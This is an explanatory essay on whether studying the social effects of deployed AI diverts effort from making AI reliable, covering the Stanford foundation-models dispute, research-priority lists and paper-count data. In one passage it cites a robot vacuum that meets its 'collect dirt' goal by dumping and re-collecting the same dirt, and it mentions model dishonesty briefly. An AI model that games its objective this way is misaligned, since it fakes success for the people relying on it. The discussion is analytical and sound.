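# Studying and deploying current AI versus making AI reliable: how the two research agendas trade off

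## What do the two research agendas consist of?

Researchers who want artificial intelligence (AI) to turn out well for society pursue two agendas. Those on the deployment-oriented agenda study the systems people already use, including whom they help or harm, what goes wrong, and how companies and governments can manage the effects. This work draws on economics, law and education research as much as on computer science. Those on the reliability-oriented agenda try to make AI systems behave dependably, either by improving current designs or by replacing them. Some critics argue that work on one agenda takes effort away from the other (the diversion claim).

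### Terms

Much of the argument concerns foundation models, a term that a group at Stanford University introduced in a 2021 report. Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), in which members of that group reply to early reactions, defines them as models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The best known are large language models, which produce text, but there are also foundation models for images and proteins. Many products share the same few models, so a flaw in one model, or a repair to it, can affect every product built on it. Official documents often use the term "general-purpose AI" for much the same thing.

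A model's architecture is its basic design, including how it represents knowledge and learns. Today's foundation models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A training algorithm adjusts these strengths, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, most leading models use the transformer architecture, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the most relevant parts of the input. Because a model's behaviour comes from training, not written rules, an engineer cannot simply look up why it gave a certain answer, and much of the reliability-oriented agenda starts from that fact.

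Developers build an AI system in three stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, a model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text, images or sound. In post-training, developers adapt the model, for instance by training it further on radiological images or by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. They then combine it with other software into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and filters to models such as GPT-5. Researchers can try to reduce an existing model's false answers by working on post-training or the surrounding software, but changing the architecture usually requires starting again from pre-training, at far greater expense.

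Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether or not the public can use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. A company that holds back a public release may therefore have deployed the system already. An internal system may have weaker safeguards than the public version and more access, such as permission to change the company's code or start training runs. Outsiders also see much less of it, since there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers to test it.

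*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows its definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. A system is more reliable if it behaves the same way when it repeats a task (consistency), copes with small changes in conditions (robustness), states confidence that matches its success (predictability), and does less damage when it fails. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, and the term causes the most confusion because people tend to take it to mean how good the system is.

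Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how consistency differs from average performance. To calculate it, they run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Two AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could both succeed in half of their runs. One always succeeds on the same half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so p is 1 or 0 for each task and the agent scores 1. The other succeeds in half of its runs on every task, so p is always 0.5 and it scores 0. Their average accuracy is the same, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, whereas the second is equally likely to fail on any task.

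Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, to mean limits on the damage that failures cause. Safety research usually has a wider meaning: work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Reliability work is a large part of it, but a chatbot that dependably helps a criminal is reliable without being safe. Capability research makes systems able to do more. The two kinds of research overlap in practice, since a model that makes fewer factual errors is both safer and more useful.

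The last term, opportunity cost, comes from economics and means the value of the best alternative that one gives up by making a choice. If a sociologist spends a year studying chatbots in schools, the reliability-oriented agenda loses whatever the sociologist would otherwise have done for it, which may be nothing. If a machine-learning engineer does the same study, the loss may be large. The diversion claim is about opportunity cost, so whether it is true depends on what the people would have done, and what the money would have funded, instead.

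### Two questions that people run together

One question is whether research on the social effects of current systems takes researchers, grants and computing power away from research on trustworthy systems. The other is whether companies should wait for safety research before deploying their products.

Deciding how to allocate research does not settle when to deploy models, or vice versa. A funder might think that far too many academics study the social effects of language models, and still be content for companies to sell the models. A regulator might value such studies highly and still want each new model held back until its developer has produced a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Careers and budgets are relevant evidence for how to allocate research, while the harm that releases do and what developers learn from them are relevant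 to when to deploy.

The two agendas' questions are linked in one way, because nobody can audit the real-world effects of a system that has no users. Delaying deployment therefore also delays part of the deployment-oriented agenda.

### Four projects

To place a given project, it helps to ask what the researchers measure or change: the system, or the people and institutions around it.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), for example, audits software that pymetrics, a private company, uses to screen job applicants. The researchers obtained the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play a set of online games. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database, then uses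 the classifier to decide which applicants to recommend. The researchers compared selection rates by race within each position. They applied the US "four-fifths rule", under which a disparity may call for investigation if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most-selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. They also counted how often the same person was rejected everywhere they applied.

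The pymetrics audit is deployment-oriented research because it left the software unchanged and measured what happened to people. It did not involve a foundation model. The classifiers are deterministic, so each one is perfectly consistent and always gives the same game play the same score, but the audit still found racial disparities.

But Stanford University (2026) reported that the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased. To find out, someone would have to trace which features of the game play drive the scores and then test a corrected classifier, which is reliability work. So calling a study an "audit" does not show which agenda it belongs to. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency, distinguishes between evaluating a hiring tool's technical behaviour and the outcomes of the whole hiring process around it. An audit of the tool alone is much closer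 to the reliability agenda.

A trial of an AI tutor is a simpler case. Researchers randomly assign some classes to use the tutor while the others carry on as before, then compare test scores. They are measuring how much the pupils learn, so even a tutor that never makes a mistake could do badly if pupils let it do their homework. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a catalogue of technical research topics, lists education among the subjects for such field tests. The trial would serve both agendas if the researchers also logged the tutor's wrong explanations and the developer used the log to improve the model.

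Work on reducing false answers changes the system, so it belongs to the reliability-oriented agenda. The same catalogue mentions training on more suitable data and building systems that cite references for their statements. It also distinguishes incompetence, where the model's internal workings represent a falsehood as true, from dishonesty, where the output contradicts what those workings represent as true. The work also belongs partly to the deployment-oriented agenda, because these faults occur in products already in use, and which false answers matter most depends on whether the users are doctors, lawyers or schoolchildren.

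Telling incompetence from dishonesty requires looking inside the model, which interpretability research tries to do. Researchers study how a network represents concepts such as deception, and whether they can intervene on those representations. Of the four projects, this one depends least on deployment, because researchers can work on a model that has never had an outside user. Yet related methods, which attribute an output to particular features of the input, could help establish who is accountable after a failure and help answer the question that the hiring audit left open. The existing tools for this are often unreliable.

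So work on each agenda can help the other. Fieldwork reveals faults for engineers to fix, and laboratory tools help auditors explain what they find. But a project that serves both agendas still takes time that researchers might have spent better on something else.

The older division of this research into near-term and long-term fits the two agendas badly. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to radically transformative AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that this division mixes up how advanced the systems are with how distant, how certain and how extreme their impacts are. These can easily vary independently. A study of how today's data-intensive software is changing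 privacy norms concerns current technology but possibly very distant effects. Similarly, interpretability research on a current model is reliability-oriented whether it is worth doing for this year's products or for much more powerful successors.

### How research programmes have listed the two

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with advanced AI, recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" in fields ranging from economics, law and philosophy to computer security and formal methods. Galef (2015) announced the letter on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, and more than 8,000 people went on to sign it, including the founders of DeepMind and several of the best-known academics in machine learning.

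Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, spelled out what that meant. Their short-term priorities stand under three headings, side by side. Two are deployment-oriented: the economic impact of AI (which jobs will machines take over, and what policies would help?) and law and ethics (who is liable when a self-driving car crashes?). The third is computer science for robust AI, which they divide into four problems:

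- Verification: proving that a system has certain formal properties, or "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not behave badly anyway, or "Did I build the right system?"
- Security: preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control: keeping meaningful human control once the system is running.

Russell and colleagues illustrate a validity failure with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can follow this instruction by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. They did not rank the headings on their list or assign budgets to them, so the list can't be used to decide what to cut when money is short. They contrasted the research on the list with research that only makes AI more capable.

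The tone was more urgent by March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for research and development to refocus on making the most powerful existing models "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust", as well as aligned with human intentions and worthy of trust. These goals nearly define the reliability-oriented agenda, or at least the branch that improves current designs. "In parallel", the letter asked developers to work with policymakers on new regulators, auditing and certification, liability rules, and institutions to cope with economic disruption. The effort for improving existing models was to come from the race to train larger ones, and nothing in the letter suggests taking it from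 audits or research on social effects.

The signatories asked for a pause on training, not deployment. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause did not imply a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market. Training is a third activity that could be delayed, separate from research and deployment.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is the most systematic list. It came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song prepared the first draft, and the participants revised it. The list covers only technical research, so it omits most of the economics and law from 2015. It divides the research into three categories.

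Risk assessment is research on how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes audits and field tests, such as the hiring audit and the tutor trial. Development is research on building trustworthy systems, which involves specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system to match, and verifying that it does. Work on false answers is part of design, and interpretability is part of verification. Control is research on monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves. In the 2025 edition, it also includes monitoring the wider AI ecosystem and helping society adapt.

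The categories overlap because the distinction between making a system trustworthy and managing an untrustworthy one depends largely on what counts as the system. Suppose that a filter blocks questions about biological weapons before they reach a language model. The filter is part of the system's design if "the system" includes both the model and the filter, but it is an external control if "the system" means the model alone.

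Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev led the writing of the current edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed a second meeting in May 2026. It keeps the aim of making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" but moves societal resilience from the control category to a new fourth category. The contributors write that they made this change because growing misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention alone is insufficient. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had adopted them. For example, they judge the science on sexual abuse imagery to be comparatively mature, and think the field mainly lacks common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

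## Why do critics say that work on today's AI diverts effort from trustworthy AI?

Most of the arguments behind the diversion claim appeared in a dispute that began in August 2021, when researchers at Stanford University opened a Center for Research on Foundation Models and published a 212-page report on such models. Critics objected that a leading university was backing a kind of AI that nobody knew how to make dependable. Hardly any of them objected to research on social effects, so the diversion claim goes further than most of what they wrote.

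### The Stanford report

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues wrote *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) as an experiment in having more than 100 people, from computer scientists to philosophers, contribute to a single survey. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, who led the writing, later worked on the audit of pymetrics' hiring software.

About 32 of the paper's roughly 160 pages, excluding references, are on society: inequity, misuse, the environment, law, economics and the ethics of using one model on a very large scale. Another 20 discuss uses in healthcare, law and education. About 20 more cover security, robustness, safety and interpretability, which belong to the reliability agenda. The paper therefore covers both agendas, and it gives more space to the technology than to its effects on people.

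Bommasani and colleagues organised their worries around emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that a model's behaviour arises from training rather than from deliberate design. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could perform a new task from a description in its prompt, which its developers had neither trained it to do nor expected. Homogenisation is the spread of the same methods and models across many products. Those products can then share flaws, which emergence makes hard to foresee. They admitted that "we cannot characterize whether the foundation is trustworthy or not". They thought the models critical to study mainly because companies were already deploying them. For example, Google's search engine, which they said had 4 billion users, relied partly on a language model called BERT.

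"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" says in its robustness chapter that foundation models will not solve every robustness problem. Models will probably continue to struggle with changes over time and with spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not in general. The paper also raises the possibility that society will need foundation models "that look quite different from what exists today", and it includes a section on when not to build a model at all.

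### What Marcus and Davis objected to

In *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, questioned whether large pretrained models should be called a foundation for AI. Programmers can write a web browser, they noted, only because the hardware and operating system beneath it store files and receive input almost without fail. They argued that a foundation for AI should take in information and reason from it with similar reliability. In their view, large pretrained models could do almost anything well enough for a demonstration, but very little of it reliably. They gave examples of blunders by GPT-3 and BERT, which newer models have since replaced, and listed seven things that a sound foundation would need, including common sense and a running record of the state of the world.

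Marcus and Davis mainly objected that the Stanford authors took future reliability for granted. Marcus and Davis acknowledged the long discussions of weaknesses such as bias, but said the Stanford authors assumed throughout that these problems would be "solved, somehow". For example, the Stanford authors wrote that foundation models could help a surgical robot "achieve accurate surgeries", and that legal reasoning appeared to be "within the future realm of possibilities". Marcus and Davis objected that nobody had explained how.

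This criticism is fair to the sentences Marcus and Davis picked, but it ignores the chapter on robustness, whose writers expected some problems to remain. Marcus and Davis also take a sentence about controlling a "combinatorial explosion" out of context, quoting it as if it explained how a model could relate images to text. The original sentence is about problems such as theorem proving, where the number of possible steps grows too fast to try them all. There was some evidence for the hope that models could help with such problems, because neural networks had already guided this kind of search in AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go.

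Marcus and Davis also accused the paper of neglecting what linguistics, psychology, software engineering and older branches of machine learning could contribute. They added that foundation models had so far only modestly affected practical AI outside a few uses such as translation and web search. Products such as ChatGPT have since made that point outdated.

Marcus and Davis's last concern, which matters most for the diversion claim, was that Stanford's report on foundation models not only suffered from tunnel vision but promoted it. They quoted the linguist Emily Bender's worry that hype about these models would "suck the oxygen out of the room" and leave other research without support. They did not object to individual researchers liking foundation models, but they argued that if Stanford put so much effort into one approach without seriously considering alternatives, the rest of the field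 would take that as a signal.

They thought large models were "worthwhile pursuing" and likely to stay commercially important, but considered it unwise to assume that these techniques would be enough. Concentrating on problems that look surmountable might work in the short term, they wrote, but still not produce a firm foundation for combining machine learning with reasoning, knowledge and human values.

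### From backing one design to studying its effects

Marcus and Davis claim that backing one way of building AI crowds out other ways, but not that studying that AI's effects on pupils, patients or job applicants crowds out work on trustworthy systems.

Bender's remark doesn't support that stronger claim either. According to the technology news site Tech Monitor, the original tweet blamed "LLMs & associated overpromises" (LLMs are large language models). Bender had also just co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a study of the harms these models do. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues advised developers to weigh environmental impact and financial cost first and to document their training data carefully. They also encouraged research directions "beyond ever larger language models". Here, researchers studied the social harms of a design and used their findings to argue for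 alternatives.

Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute thought that social research was losing out. Tech Monitor reported Whittaker's complaint that the new term "foundation model" would bury earlier criticism. People who searched for the term would not learn that, in Whittaker's account, Google had fired Timnit Gebru, Bender's co-author, for criticising large language models.

In *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education*, Blodgett and Madaio (2021) explicitly claim that effort is being diverted, but they are writing about building products. They say that devoting time and resources to educational technology built on foundation models "diverts our attention" from other technology that people might develop, and from the question of whether to develop any. They compare the promises made for foundation models with those made for massive open online courses, which would supposedly educate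 people who could not afford university. Most people who used and completed those courses were already well-educated and came from rich countries. Blodgett and Madaio expected harm "even if foundation models work as described", for example because teachers would lose their say over what and how to teach, so making the models more reliable would not remove their objection.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) come closest to the stronger claim in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They argued that scholars, journalists and policymakers debate whether AI systems are ethical but often skip the prior question of whether the systems work. In Michigan, for instance, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment-benefit fraud, and one person accused had to file for bankruptcy. Raji and colleagues searched a public repository of more than 800 AI controversies and selected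 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology had failed. They sorted the failures by cause, from tasks no system could do, such as detecting criminality from a face, to sellers' overstated claims.

Raji and colleagues borrowed the word "criti-hype" from the scholar Lee Vinsel for criticism that relies on hype about a technology. For instance, someone who warns that a recommendation algorithm controls how people vote may have believed the company's marketing. The researchers saw the same habit in audits of hiring tools, which concentrate on the four-fifths rule (the rule applied in the pymetrics audit) and rarely test whether the tool predicts anything useful.

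If this is right, some deployment-oriented research draws attention away from whether systems work. But Raji and colleagues were writing about deployed software in general, and they did not measure whether reliability research lost people or money. They wanted policymakers and organisations to hold products to basic performance standards, which would mean more work on systems in use. They also called fears of AI escaping human control "extremely premature", so their criticism applied to some safety research too.

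The claim that studying social effects takes effort from trustworthy AI extends what these critics wrote, and it needs its own argument.

### The argument, premise by premise

Marcus and Davis did not set out their case as a formal argument, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Developers cannot make current designs reliable enough by adapting them, whether through post-training or through filters and other software around the model.
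2. A different design would be more reliable, and researchers could find it if enough of them tried.
3. Effort follows attention. When a prestigious institution backs one design, researchers, funders and journals move towards it.
4. Effort is limited, so the people and money that move would otherwise have gone to the better design.

If all four are true, backing foundation models delays trustworthy AI. The diversion claim also requires that studying and managing the social effects of current models either uses up the same limited effort or attracts more effort to those models.

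The argument fails if no better design exists. Society would then lose nothing by neglecting alternatives, and if current designs were unreliable, the sensible response would be to restrict what people use AI for. The argument is also much weaker if adaptation works, because improving foundation models would then be a way of making AI trustworthy. In that case, Marcus and Davis and the Stanford authors disagree mainly about how to divide reliability work between improving current designs and replacing them.

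Two experienced researchers supported the premise that effort follows attention. Davis told Tech Monitor that "you can hardly get a paper published these days" unless it uses a large language model. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley with more than forty years in AI, said in *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021) that "we over-invest in current paradigms" and miss big ideas emerging in neglected areas. He called this an explore-exploit dilemma, in which researchers must divide their time between exploiting what already works and exploring what might work better. His example of a breakthrough was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped revive interest in neural networks. Both researchers' impressions have some value as evidence, but neither researcher counted papers or grants.

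Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, describe how path dependency can keep a design neglected. Once a field's hardware, software and skills fit one design, a rival may do badly for reasons unrelated to its merits. For example, neurons in the brain respond with brief spikes when their inputs change, and artificial "spiking" networks that imitated this would use much less energy. Researchers have known of the idea since the 1990s, but it never caught on, largely because standard chips are badly suited to it. The success of transformers is therefore weak evidence that nothing better exists. But the example is about energy use, and doesn't show that spiking networks would be more trustworthy.

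Fishman and Hancox-Li also point out that a foundation model need not be a transformer. Strictly speaking, then, Marcus and Davis object to the method of training a large neural network on broad data and then adapting it, so a new architecture trained the same way might not satisfy them.

Money, as well as prestige, could steer research. In Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, an open-source AI group, compared industry control of AI research to the control that led doctors to endorse cigarettes in the 1950s. The Stanford centre disclosed that it was receiving funds from Google and Microsoft as of July 2022, but said the money was not directly related to the report. The disclosure alone does not show that the companies influenced what the centre studied.

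The critics' argument assumes that effort is limited, which has to be true of the field as a whole and over time. Suppose 20 of a field's 100 researchers work on alternative designs. Excitement about foundation models then triples the field to 300, of whom 30 work on alternatives. The share working on alternatives has fallen from 20% to 10%, but the number has risen. To show that the excitement diverted effort, the critics would need to show that more than 30 people would have worked on alternatives without it.

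Malik's remedy also suggests that not all effort comes from the same pool. Malik thought it sensible for large companies to invest in language models, but wanted universities to "let a thousand flowers bloom". Bommasani and colleagues noted that the cost of training the largest models already excluded most academics, so universities could hardly have competed anyway. They partly agreed with the critics, writing that academics can find defects in models that companies release, but that this might not be enough to design better ones. They also noted how much language research depended on BERT, which they called a "somewhat arbitrary" choice of model.

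Concern about the diversity of research continued after the dispute. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who also surveyed 475 others, gave the diversity of research approaches its own chapter, separate from the chapters on trustworthiness and on ethics and safety.

Whether social research takes effort away from trustworthy AI depends on who does it. Liang told Tech Monitor that AI needed social scientists, ethicists and political scientists. Few of them would otherwise be designing architectures. A machine-learning engineer who spends a year auditing chatbots is more likely to have been diverted from that work. Social research might also draw effort toward current models indirectly, by making them look permanent. Marcus and Davis quote the computer scientist Mark Riedl's objection that the name "foundation models" presupposes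 that they are "inevitable to any future in AI". A study of how schools should manage chatbots could have a similar effect, although a study that found serious harm might have the opposite one.

### The Stanford reply

Bommasani and Liang answered their critics in a Stanford HAI post on 18 October 2021 and conceded some of the disputed points. They wrote that existing models "provide shaky foundations in significant ways" and that they did not believe foundation models alone were the foundation of AI. They had chosen the word "foundation" because builders lay a foundation first and it is useless until they build on it.

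Their main argument was that the models were already in wide use, so the risks needed study whatever the merits of the design. Language researchers had adopted BERT almost everywhere, and Google, Facebook and Microsoft were putting such models into products that affect billions of people. If Marcus and Davis are right that the models are unreliable, there is, if anything, more reason to study what these products do to people. This shows that the research is worth doing, but a funder could agree and still think that it gets too large a share of the budget.

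Bommasani and Liang also saw an advantage in homogenisation, because researchers can concentrate on making a few models more robust or less biased. This advantage holds only if adaptation or retraining can fix the faults, which Marcus and Davis doubt.

In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued for addressing these risks early. He estimated that new capabilities take between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond. By the time a problem is obvious, society may depend on the models too heavily to start over. Steinhardt compared this to fixing a rocket during take-off instead of on the launchpad. He recommended largely technical work, such as forecasting AI progress, looking for dangerous behaviour and detecting anomalies, which would count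 as reliability research even though it studies current models. His point about dependence also supports the critics' case, since it implies that switching to a better design gets harder every year.

Bommasani and Liang wrote that attention to foundation models "need not displace or deprioritize other types of research". They pointed out that members of their centre also did research unrelated to foundation models, or even at odds with them. This shows that one group can do both, but it is weak evidence about the wider field, because Marcus and Davis were worried about the students, reviewers and funders elsewhere who are influenced by Stanford. Liang told Tech Monitor that the authors had never meant to warp the field's priorities, but a report can do so unintentionally.

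Bommasani and Liang also argued that researchers can combine foundation models with other approaches. In methods such as probabilistic programs, a person writes down how causes produce effects, for instance how diseases produce symptoms. To make a diagnosis, the program must work backwards from the symptoms, which is slow when there are many possible causes. A foundation model could quickly propose a few likely diseases, and the program could then check them. Bommasani and Liang compared this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. If such hybrids work, some of the effort that goes into foundation models also advances the alternatives. Marcus and Davis similarly hoped to integrate machine learning with reasoning and knowledge. Researchers still disagree about how much of the system should be a foundation model and whether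 the structured part would make the whole reliable.

In *Beyond "Release" vs. "Not Release"* (2021), Girish Sastry argued that deployment is a research subject in its own right. Sastry saw many options between publishing a model and keeping it secret, such as letting trusted auditors inspect its internals while ordinary users can only send it text. Designing these options takes law, political science and economics as well as computer science, and Sastry thought universities were well placed to do it. Stanford CRFM took up the idea in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022). This research could directly help efforts to make AI reliable, because outsiders who can inspect a model's internals can study and improve it as well as audit it.

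### Which premises are empirical

Researchers could test whether effort follows attention and whether effort on one design reduces effort on others. They could count papers, jobs, grants and computing time to see whether work on other designs shrank as foundation models grew. To test whether the argument extends to the deployment-oriented agenda, they could ask people who study AI's social effects what they did before and what they would be doing if they weren't studying those effects.

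Measurement can only partly settle whether adaptation can make current designs reliable enough. Researchers can measure how consistency and robustness change from one generation of models to the next, but past failures cannot prove that success is impossible. How reliable is "enough" also depends on the use, since surgery requires a lower error rate than film recommendations.

Whether a better design exists is also an empirical question, but the only conclusive test is to build one, which takes the effort that critics say is missing. The lack of a working alternative is therefore weak evidence against them. It doesn't support their view either, so they still need some positive reason, such as results from small prototypes, to think that a particular alternative would be more reliable.

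Weighing harm to today's users against a chance of more trustworthy systems later is a value judgement, so two funders who agreed on every premise could still divide the same budget differently.

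## Do the two agendas compete for the same people, money and computing power?

Economists call a resource rival if one use of it leaves less for other uses. Computer chips are rival, unlike a published dataset, which any number of people can study at once. The diversion claim depends on the two agendas needing the same rival resources, and for the most part they do not. Few of the people who study AI's social effects are trained to design AI systems, and their studies use few chips. Competition is much stronger inside AI companies, where safety researchers share specialists and chips with those who build more capable models and those who serve customers.

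### Public attention

In 2023 critics made the opposite charge, that talk of future catastrophe distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. That March OpenAI had released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute had published its call for a pause, and newspapers had begun to discuss whether AI might wipe out humanity. Meredith Whittaker said in June that a "ghost story" was diverting attention from the problem that regulation needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who had published work the year before on AI that fails to function, said that science-fiction narratives distracted from problems people could start on today. In October Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifted resources and legislators' attention.

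An essay in the magazine Undark suggests that companies might welcome the distraction because warning of a hypothetical threat costs them far less than dealing with the harm their products do now. That is a reason to be suspicious of the companies, but it doesn't show that the public was distracted.

The 2023 charge is only roughly the reverse of the diversion claim, because people who fear extinction often study today's models, and people who worry about today's harms may want more reliable software, as Raji does. But both assume that attention to one AI problem takes attention away from another, and researchers can test that assumption.

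*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks. If reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, participants who read the catastrophe headlines should be less worried about bias, misinformation and job losses than those who did not.

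Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but their worry about immediate harms stayed high. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Because participants were randomly assigned what to read, the experiments are good evidence about how headlines affect worry, but weaker evidence about how they affect where people put their effort. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but a legislator with one free afternoon has to choose between two hearings. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

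The actions of governments and donors in 2023 fit the same pattern. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October, when concern about catastrophe was high, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Google searches for algorithmic bias, and for well-known critics such as Whittaker and Bender, held steady or rose after the spring. This doesn't prove that talk of catastrophe drew no attention or support away from present harms, since interest in AI in general was growing after the release of ChatGPT, and interest in present harms might have grown even faster without that talk.

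In one clear case, the two agendas competed for a fixed number of sessions at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to issues such as bias.

Concerns about AI compete when space is limited, such as on an agenda or in a bill that is already too long. But one remedy can sometimes address two concerns. Burning less coal reduces both air pollution and climate change, although campaigners on the two issues may have different priorities. Similarly, requiring AI companies to report serious incidents would help both people who study harm to users and engineers who want to know how their systems fail.

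### Published research

Counts of published papers come closer to measuring effort. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and have authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "bias", "robustness" and "oversight", then used a language model to check which matches concerned safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, which the model sorted into eight categories.

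Company research concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Most of this work takes place before deployment. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities, and company attention to it had declined.

Strauss and colleagues also searched the whole collection for words related to high-stakes deployment problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They weighted the counts by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half an OpenAI paper. They found 67 company papers on these problems (4% of all company papers) and 217 university papers (6% of all university papers). Only 6 of the company papers dealt with behavioural problems such as persuasion and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. No paper from either group covered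 addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

These findings count against the claim that studying deployed AI takes effort away from work on trustworthy AI. If it did, we would expect many such studies, but Strauss and colleagues say too little research examines AI systems in real-world use.

The row for "all generative AI" papers in the researchers' tables leaves out the safety papers, so dividing the number of safety papers by that row overstates their share. After the adjustment for authorship, the universities produced 438 safety papers and 3,140 others, and the companies produced 255 and 1,272. Safety papers were therefore 12% of the universities' total and about 17% of the companies', not 14% and 20%.

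The 4% and 6% are also shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety research, and many of the papers that matched the search are not safety research. Among the matching papers on finance, for instance, only 18% are. A paper on training a model to read financial reports would match, although it has nothing to do with harm. Strauss and colleagues give such a percentage for each topic, and applying these percentages suggests that roughly 110 of the 284 matching papers are safety research. That would be about a sixth of all the safety papers, which is more than 4% or 6% but still a small share.

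Even this estimate is rough, because it depends on the choice of search terms. The search for medical papers used terms for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it would miss a paper that mentions only patients. None of the topics covers schools. The collection includes only papers that mention terms such as "language model" or "transformer", so it could easily miss a study like the audit of pymetrics' hiring software, which did not involve a foundation model.

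The categories may also make the companies' work look more concentrated than it is. The language model put each paper into a single category, and the definition of alignment research covers only work before deployment, so several papers on sycophancy, a fault that users of deployed chatbots encounter, were classed as alignment. The testing papers are less ambiguous. Strauss and colleagues had two language models examine them, and only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems in use.

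Judging by the paper counts, most of the competition for researchers probably comes from work on making generative AI more capable or applying it. The collection has more than six other papers for every safety paper, and most of them are on those two topics. If all of the roughly 170 matching papers outside safety research had been about reliability instead, the number of safety papers would have risen by about a quarter. It would have risen by the same amount if only about 4% of all the non-safety papers had been about reliability. Anyone who wants more people to work on trustworthy AI has far more to gain by recruiting from the rest of the field than from the few who study deployment.

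Strauss and colleagues think the gap has two causes. Companies have commercial reasons not to publicise their products' faults, and concern about existential risk has led researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger. If the second explanation is right, safety research is taking effort from the study of deployment, rather than the other way round. We can't tell from the paper counts whether this has happened. Concern about existential risk may have drawn researchers away from studying bias, but it may equally have drawn in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. In that case, the share of work on bias would fall even if nobody stopped working on it.

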